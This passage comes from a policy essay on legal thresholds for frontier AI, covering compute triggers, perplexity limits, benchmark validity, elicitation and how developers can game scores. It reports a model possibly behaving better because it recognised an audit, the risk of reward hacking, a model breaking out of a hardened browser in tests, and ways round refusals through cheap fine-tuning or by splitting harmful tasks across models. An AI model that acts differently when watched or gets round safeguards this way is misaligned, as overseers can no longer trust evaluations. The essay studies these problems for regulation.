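A level of performance that took $10^{25}$ FLOP to reach in December 2023 would take about $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ three years later, or 23 times less. The estimated halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, which gives a reduction of between 6 and about 150 times. Even at the slow end, developers could now match a model that just reached the EU threshold in 2023 while using much less compute than the threshold.

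In December 2026 McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than the American threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, many of them far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The models below the threshold include some that advanced the frontier. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold, because the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

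Nesov's caveat matters because SB 53 covers a developer that has trained even one model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, but the duty to publish a report at release applies only to models above that threshold. Anthropic could therefore be covered while many of its models are not. 机器之心 reports that since June Anthropic has been asking lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to $10^{25}$. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than $10^{26}$ FLOP in a single run.

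Reinforcement learning is a large part of the reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast in the last two years it covered as in the two before. The acceleration began around April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason before answering. This weakens the case for Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute. The advice was reasonable when later training used very little compute, although they already noted that improvements after pretraining could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute.

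Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, is another way past the compute filter, because the small model gains ability from the compute used to train the larger one. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its much larger R1 model. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard high-school mathematics contest, while a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 47%. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than 5 million dollars.

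A compute threshold also can't reflect computation done after training. In 2024 Snell and colleagues showed that a small model given extra computing time for each answer could beat a model 14 times larger, though only on problems where the small model already had some success. A customer with a large budget can get more ability out of a model than its developer's compute figure suggests, and may do so long after the law has classified the model.

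Hooker was largely right about the facts, but a filter can still be useful if officials have a way to catch what it misses. The EU can designate models that its threshold misses, although somebody has to notice them first. Using training compute to decide who pays for damage would be much harder to justify. Suppose a state made developers strictly liable for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Victims of the computer worm could recover without proving carelessness if a model above the threshold wrote it, but they would have to prove negligence if the model was equally capable and trained more efficiently with less compute. Developers would also have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

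### How many models the thresholds catch

As computing power grows, more models exceed a compute threshold, though algorithmic progress lets some capable models stay below it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected that total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

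| Threshold | Released models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The law may cover more or fewer models than these forecasts count, because some models will never reach the European or American market and some companies may take on duties by modifying another company's model. But if the forecast is roughly right, a threshold originally meant to identify a few exceptional models will cover fairly ordinary ones, and regulators will spend much of their time on models that are no longer near the frontier.

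The count of models above $10^{26}$ FLOP now looks less certain than the table suggests, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used in training and outsiders have to infer it. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, but after McCandlish's disclosure he concluded that versions 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below $10^{26}$. That correction moved more models below the threshold than had been counted above it in April 2025. It also suggests that the forecast for $10^{26}$ may be too high, since Kumar and Manning assumed that developers would keep putting compute into large training runs in the same proportions as before.

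They also tried a moving threshold of the kind Hooker wanted. If the law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, it would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan for that number, but a developer would have more trouble planning because its duties would depend on the size of a rival's training run, which the rival might keep secret.

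### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and Ramakrishnan, whose work on tort law appears earlier, propose regulating companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, instead of using the model as the trigger. Much of the risk depends on how a company behaves across all its projects, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally before release. A rule about the company also doesn't need rewriting whenever training methods change.

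Kaplan's account of compute supports them. 机器之心 reports that he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Only the link between the size of a single training run and the resulting model's ability has weakened. Total research spending would include the cost of those experiments, which a limit on single training runs leaves out.

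Spending is also an imperfect measure of capability. A company can build a capable model cheaply by distilling a rival's, and a large company can spend billions on mediocre models. Accountants would have to decide which engineers and chips count as AI research. Revenue, which California uses alongside compute, is easier to audit but less closely related to danger. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train the most capable model in the world and still avoid SB 53's heaviest duties.

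A company's size affects whether it can pay for harm, but it doesn't show whether a dangerous ability contributed to that harm. The same company may release one model that writes computer worms and another that sorts photographs, and a rule based on spending would treat both alike. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is therefore more convincing as a way to choose whom to supervise than as a way to allocate losses.

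### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure that is closer to ability than compute is but still doesn't require a test for each danger. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of $T$ tokens, the average loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

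where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is $e^L$. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Researchers often report $L$ itself and call it log-perplexity.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, argues more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Perplexity doesn't max out as ordinary benchmarks do, it may give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Unlike compute, it also reflects improvements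 in algorithms.

Pretraining loss can also change quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model in November was at 0.732. At the recent pace, OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months, which is very little time to negotiate an industry standard, let alone a statute.

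Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of one quarter, for a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of one half. The whole word still has a probability of one quarter, but the loss per token is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would place Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but companies would also need a common test text that no model had seen in training. OpenAI used a small sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks other differences in data and training methods would still make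 the scores hard to regulate.

Kaplan answered Pachocki on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most damaging is that it ignores everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index:

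| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's data, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

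Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make a model's perplexity look worse without hurting the finished product. They could change the final stage of training or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't choose models by perplexity, so a company would lose little business by doing this. But it could lower its score on a broad capability index only by selling a worse product or lying.

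Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated audits, misbehavior scores fell as the underlying model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better because it recognized the audit. He also concedes OpenAI's finding that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

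Some of this criticism applies to a cruder proposal than Pachocki's, since he asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and he and Kaplan may largely agree. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI research is done by AI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise argues that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as performance. This combination would be harder to game than perplexity alone and would miss less. But the capability index is built from benchmark scores, so a law that adopted it would still depend on the quality of the tests.

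## Whether the tests measure what the law cares about

A capability test can support a legal trigger only through a series of inferences. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 practice hacking exercises, and a legislature wants to use that score to make the developer pay for the computer worm in the earlier example. The legislature first has to infer that the model can break into real networks, which requires evidence that the exercises resemble real attacks and that the testers brought out the model's full ability. It then has to infer that people who use the model succeed at attacks they would otherwise fail at, which requires comparing people working with and without it. Finally, it has to infer that those extra successes add enough expected harm to justify the rule, which requires estimating how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage a successful one does.

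### From a score to an ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. To have high construct validity, a hacking test should cover all the main parts of an attack, including those that are hard to turn into exercises, and its scores should predict success against real networks. Its scores should also track those on other hacking tests (convergent validity) more closely than those on tests of something else, such as following formatting instructions (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts convergent and discriminant validity to 56 AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

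Many published benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started from 46,114 papers at leading conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. About 78% of these papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

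The review has limits as a guide for lawmakers. It left out tests that AI companies released without peer review, including many of the tests for dangerous abilities. Its ratings also involved judgment, and two people who reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. Still, a legislature that wants an existing test would have to choose from this literature or from company tests that outsiders have examined even less.

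A test can mislead even if every question is correct. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Similarly, a model's score on a hacking test made of short, self-contained puzzles might be a poor predictor of how well it could carry out a month-long attack on a bank.

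OpenAI found plainer faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that it released in August 2024. A model gets a description of a software bug and writes a fix, which hidden checks then test. Three engineers had independently reviewed each problem before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden checks required a function name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

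Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. The problems come from public code that companies use for training, and OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes from memory.

The flawed checks lower scores, while the leaked answers raise them. The audit found flaws in 82 of the 138 problems it reviewed, or 16.4% of the whole set. If no model could solve those 82 without leaked answers, the highest possible score without them would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and for at least one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes it had seen in training. If a legislature had set a threshold of 85% on this test in 2024, a model might have been able to cross it only by remembering answers. OpenAI published the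 audit 18 months after it released the benchmark, and until then a court would have had little reason to doubt the scores.

### How the test setup changes the score

A score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, further training and time. A clear example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, run by the organization ARC Prize. The test compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure that appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

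The difference comes from what the standard software deletes. OpenAI's models write out private reasoning before they act. When OpenAI looked into the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the software deleted this reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them.

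Other teams have reported gaps as large or larger. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for running AI agents, says its software raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. Strands is promoting its own product, and the two scores may not be fully comparable.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games only) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
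| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard setup. It told OpenAI, according to The Decoder, that a common approach without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup compares models under identical minimal conditions, while the adapted one shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

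A statute with an 80% threshold would have to choose between the two scores, because GPT-6.2 Astra is above the threshold on one setup and below it on the other. If the trigger is meant to detect danger, the higher score is the better choice, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products and an attacker would have them too. A rule that moves responsibility to a professional because the model is competent needs a score from the setup the professional uses. A hospital whose software deletes the model's reasoning after every step may get performance closer to the 70% score.

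GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on how long it reasons, which users can choose. On the standard setup, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. On the adapted setup it was at least 96.7% at every level of effort, but the best result came from "high" rather than "max", so even a rule that required the adapted setup and maximum effort would have missed the model's best score by about a point. ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety test, and gaps this wide may be unusual. But anyone who writes a numerical threshold into law also has to specify the tools, settings and budget for the test, and keep that specification up to date.

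### Sampling error

Even a well-designed test contains only a sample of the tasks a model might face, so luck affects the score. Suppose the legal threshold is 50% and a model solves 46 of 100 tasks. If $\hat p$ is the share it solved and $n$ is the number of tasks, the usual approximate 95% interval for its true success rate is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For a model that solves 46 of 100 tasks, this gives $0.46 \pm 0.098$, or about 36% to 56%, so the model could be well below the threshold or somewhat above it. If it solves 460 of 1,000 tasks, the interval is $0.46 \pm 0.031$, or about 43% to 49%, entirely below the threshold. Using ten times as many tasks makes the interval about 3.2 times narrower, because its width is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

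Luck can also put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. By the same arithmetic, a model that truly solves 46% of such tasks would still get 50 or more right on roughly one 100-task test in four, but it would reach 500 on a 1,000-task test less than 1% of the time. A statute that uses a 100-task test therefore has to specify how to treat a model whose interval includes the threshold. Lawmakers would often have to calculate the interval themselves, since only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

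The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, and they often aren't. Say the 100 tasks consist of 10 tasks on each of 10 computer systems, and a model that can handle one task on a system can usually handle the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tasks by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the divisor is 3.7. The 100 tasks carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 27% to 65%.

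More tasks reduce this kind of error, but they do nothing about a poor choice of tasks. Imagine that all the exercises use networks without active defenders, and that this makes the model look 10 percentage points better than it would be in practice. Combining that constant bias with the sampling error (about 5 points for 100 tasks and 1.6 for 1,000) gives a typical total error of

$$\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2} \approx 11.2 \quad\text{or}\quad \sqrt{10^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 10.1$$

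points. The larger test costs ten times as much and is hardly more accurate. It may even do some harm in court, because a narrow interval looks convincing and says nothing about the bias. All 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified came from 12 open-source projects written in the Python language. Adding 5,000 more from the same projects would give a very precise estimate of how well a model repairs those 12 projects.

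### From ability to uplift

In biology, researchers have now measured both ability and uplift (the extra help a model gives its users) for models of the same generation, and the two measures gave very different results.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access answered an average of 22.1% correctly on questions chosen to match their specialties. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly and outscored 94% of the experts. A legal trigger set at expert level on this test would have covered o3.

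*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that kind of knowledge helps beginners in a physical laboratory. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety filters turned off. Participants worked without help from staff for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

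The main outcome was success on the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI being a considerable hindrance or a considerable help.

The trial was too small for a firm conclusion because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with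 an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Results differ for written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten participants without a science background did the written questions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did the coding tasks. Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

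These results are compatible. The models had the knowledge, and it helped novices a great deal on written tasks but much less with physical work. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In their trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Experts might get more out of the same model, so a law that relies on uplift has to specify whose uplift counts. Anthropic's weapons threshold, for example, refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", which is roughly the group the trial tested.

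The trial is also weak evidence about the models of December 2026. The strongest models available to the AI group were from mid-2025, and two newer ones arrived during the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because later tools and more practiced users could change it. Participants also had some advantages over an attacker, since they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. One of the trial's two funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of AI companies and was consulted on the design, but the investigators registered their main outcome in advance, which makes it harder to shape the result afterward.

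An eight-week trial of every new model would always produce results too late. Regulators could instead use occasional trials to calibrate cheaper tests. If models that score 20 points higher on a question test also help people succeed more often in the laboratory, the question test has some predictive validity. If they don't, there is no good reason to think a trigger based on that test tracks danger. One trial of one generation of models can't show which is true.

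Ability may translate into uplift more directly in hacking, because an attack on a computer network happens entirely on computers and a model with the right tools can carry it out without relying on a person's skill. When Astra broke out of a hardened browser in OpenAI's tests, it did the technical work itself. That makes hacking a better candidate for a capability trigger than biology, although a test against a single browser leaves out the defenders who might notice an intrusion and respond.

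### From uplift to expected harm

Knowing how much a model helps an attacker is still not enough to estimate harm. A simple version of the calculation is

$$\Delta H = N(p_1 - p_0)D$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances of success without and with the model, and $D$ is the average damage from a success. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 1.4%, and a successful attack does 50 million dollars of damage. With 200 attempts a year, the model adds 40 million dollars of expected harm. With two attempts a year it adds 400,000 dollars. The capability score and the uplift are the same in both cases.

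The formula also shows why a ratio such as 1.4 can mislead. If the chance of success starts at 50%, the same ratio raises it to 70%, an increase 50 times larger than in the example. $N$ may also rise, because a model that makes an attack look easy may lead people to try one who otherwise never would have. Police records and insurance claims could help estimate these numbers for ordinary computer crime, but there are so few past cases of attacks with new biological weapons that any estimate would rest mostly on expert opinion.

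The Relevance premise therefore has only partial support. If a rule makes developers pay for harm no matter how careful they were, but only for models above the threshold, that limit needs a justification, and the test score provides only part of it.

### Allowing for error

Defenders of capability triggers can accept much of this and adjust the design, for example by setting the legal threshold below the level of ability that would be dangerous. Google DeepMind uses its alert threshold this way internally. A margin of 10 percentage points would cover the sampling error of the 100-task test above, but it would be far too small to cover the difference of almost 70 points that Strands Agents reported for Claude Opus 5. A margin that wide would put many harmless models over the threshold, so testers first need to get better at eliciting what models can do, and the margin can then cover the errors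 that remain.

A regulator can also combine several tests. If each of three tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time ($0.2^3$). But if all three run on software that deletes the model's reasoning, they will tend to fail together, and the chance of a miss may stay close to 20%. Different tests can also share questions, since about 43% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues reused data from earlier ones. A sensible combination would mix question tests, long practical exercises and trials with people. It would still produce more false alarms than a single test if any one of the tests could set off the trigger. With a 10% false-alarm rate on each of three independent tests, a harmless model would be flagged by at least one of them 27% of the time.

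The most promising reply is to apply the law to a model unless its developer can rule out the ability, which is roughly how Anthropic decided to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Under a 50% threshold, a model that solved 46 of 100 tasks would be covered, because its true rate could be as high as 56%. If it solved 460 of 1,000, the developer could narrowly rule out 50%. The developer would then have a reason to pay for larger tests and stronger elicitation, and a low score from a half-hearted test would not exempt it from the duty.

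The same approach works for uplift. A law that presumed danger unless the developer could rule out a twofold increase in success would have covered the models in the Active Site trial, because the trial's intervals run up to 2.62. If the threshold were a threefold increase, the trial would have supported exempting them, at least for novices. Lawmakers would have to choose the multiple, because there is no scientific answer to how much uplift is too much.

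As with Claude Opus 4, failing to rule out an ability is a better reason for precautions than for damages, so in a lawsuit it should create only a rebuttable presumption. A court could presume that the worm-writing model was able to produce the attack and let the developer bring better evidence that it wasn't. If the threshold is so broad that no developer can ever rule out meeting it, every frontier model is covered, and a simpler rule about frontier developers would achieve the same result at less cost.

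### What changes after the test

A model's effective ability can grow after its developer has tested and released it, even if nobody alters the model. The Strands Agents software is an example, if its figures are accurate, because anyone can download the toolkit and connect it to a model that scored poorly without it. Results from the ARC Prize contest also suggest this. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning team on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56% with an open-source system that runs offline. That is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard setup, although the contest and the public ranking may not use the same games.

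Models can also build tools for themselves. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a protected space for running code, it wrote a new set of programs for each game, including search algorithms and planners. In one maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, and then one to predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which is fair when comparing it with human players who had no such help. The combined performance is the relevant measure for a legal trigger based on danger.

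Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model more deeply. In 2023, Qi and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow nearly any harmful instruction by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The fine-tuning removed the model's tendency to refuse and probably added no new ability, but a developer that tested only the original model would have underestimated what a customer could get from it. DeepSeek's distilled models, described earlier, show that further training can also add ability.

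Two models that each look safe can be dangerous together. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt split harmful tasks into parts. They gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but openly harmful parts to a weaker model that refuses less. On tasks such as writing insecure code, the pair succeeded much more often than either model alone. Testing models one at a time can't detect this, and it is hard to say which developer's model crossed the threshold.

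A statute therefore has to say which date's score counts. Suppose the worm-writing model scored 46% when its developer released it in January. In June a stranger publishes free software that raises the score to 80%, and the attack happens in September. If liability depends on the January score, the developer can plan for it, but the businesses that the worm damaged bear the risk of every later improvement. If it depends on the September score, the developer pays partly for the effects of someone else's software.

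The fairest answer probably depends on how much control the developer still has. A company that runs the model on its own servers can retest it when better tools appear and restrict it or add filters, so a duty to retest makes sense. A company that has let people download the model can't take it back, so its estimate before release should leave room for tools that don't exist yet. If a deployer takes a model over the threshold by adding tools or extra training, the deployer is often better placed to test the result, because the developer may never learn that the new system exists.

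## How a legal threshold changes the behavior of those it measures

Even a tester who wants an accurate score can get a wrong one through bad luck or too little elicitation, and a developer that will lose money if the score is high may not want an accurate one. The Resistance premise holds only if nobody can easily change the score without changing the ability.

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. For example, a central bank might notice that prices follow the money supply and set a target for it. Banks and borrowers then change their behavior, and prices stop following the money supply. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes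 a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this wording to AI benchmarks.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), following a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, describes four ways a measure can fail when people use it as a target. A score is partly luck, so picking the model with the best score also selects for luck (regressional). A relationship that holds for ordinary scores may fail at extreme ones (extremal). Someone may raise the score without changing the ability, such as by teaching a model the answers (causal). And people with other goals may game the measure (adversarial). A legal trigger mainly has to withstand adversarial gaming, but a developer can use the other three mechanisms to game it.

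The damage from optimizing a measure depends on how far the measure can diverge from the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which extreme gaps between the two are fairly common and optimizing the measure too hard undermines the goal. The gap can be very large for capability scores, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 show. A developer that prefers the lower score can choose the standard setup and say, correctly, that it makes comparisons fair. A wider range of defensible scores lets a dishonest tester report a favorable result with less concealment.

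### Low scores and high scores

Whether developers game a test to raise or lower their model's score depends on the score's legal consequences. If a state makes developers strictly liable for damage by any model that solves more than 50% of a set of hacking exercises, the developer of the worm-writing model wants a low score. If the state protects developers of medical models from lawsuits when their models answer 90% of a set of diagnostic questions correctly, those developers want a high score.

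| Route | If a high score brings burdens | If a high score brings protection |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Testers get too little time or too few tools | Testers get more than any ordinary user will have |
| Choice of tests | Tests on which the model does badly | Tests on which it does well |
| Selective publication | The lowest of several results | The highest of several results |
| Splitting or relabeling | Spreading an ability over several products | Testing a better version than the one on sale |
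| Stopping at the line | Just below it | Just above it, with no margin |
| Not testing | No score, so no burden | Nothing to gain |

Other interests can counter the incentive to score low. A company that advertises its model as the best at finding software flaws will have trouble telling a regulator that the model can't hack, at least if customers and regulators look at the same test. If a high autonomy score moved liability from a hospital to a developer, the hospital would have a reason to expose weak elicitation by the developer, and the developer would have a reason to expose a test that overstated the model's abilities. The worm case lacks this check from an opposing party, because the victims are strangers who had no reason to test the model before the attack.

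### Choosing among many results

The best-documented case in AI involves companies seeking high scores. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and asks them to vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking that companies like to advertise. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site using 2 million of these contests, which covered 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some companies tested many versions privately and then published only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta in early 2025, when Meta was about to release Llama 4. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for images.

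To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of one model. They scored 1069 and 1052, and four models from other companies or laboratories could fit between them on the leaderboard. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which made both models and competes on the leaderboard.

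The site's operator replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can choose among its scores profits from noise. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard error $s$ of about 10 points. If a company tests $n$ identical copies and publishes the best, the average overstatement is

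$$c_n \times s$$

where $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two copies and 2.0 for 27, so the published score would be about 6 or 20 points too high. LMArena puts the gain at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it points out that the gain disappears as new visitors vote. The two estimates are compatible, since more votes mean a smaller $s$.

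A developer could get a model under a legal threshold without reporting any false numbers, by repeating the test and reporting only the lowest score. Suppose the threshold is solving 50% of hacking exercises. A model that truly solves 54% will score below 50% on about 18% of 100-task tests. If its developer runs five tests with fresh tasks and reports only the lowest score, that score will be below 50% about 64% of the time.

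A company can also train for the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with live voters. The objection is fair for Arena, but a statute would probably use a test more like ArenaHard, because courts need one that stays the same.

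Llama 4 is also an example of relabeling. The version of its Maverick model that reached second place on the leaderboard in April 2025 was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation and that the public could not download. A safe harbor based on that score would have protected the public version even though the score came from a different one.

### French firms with 49 employees

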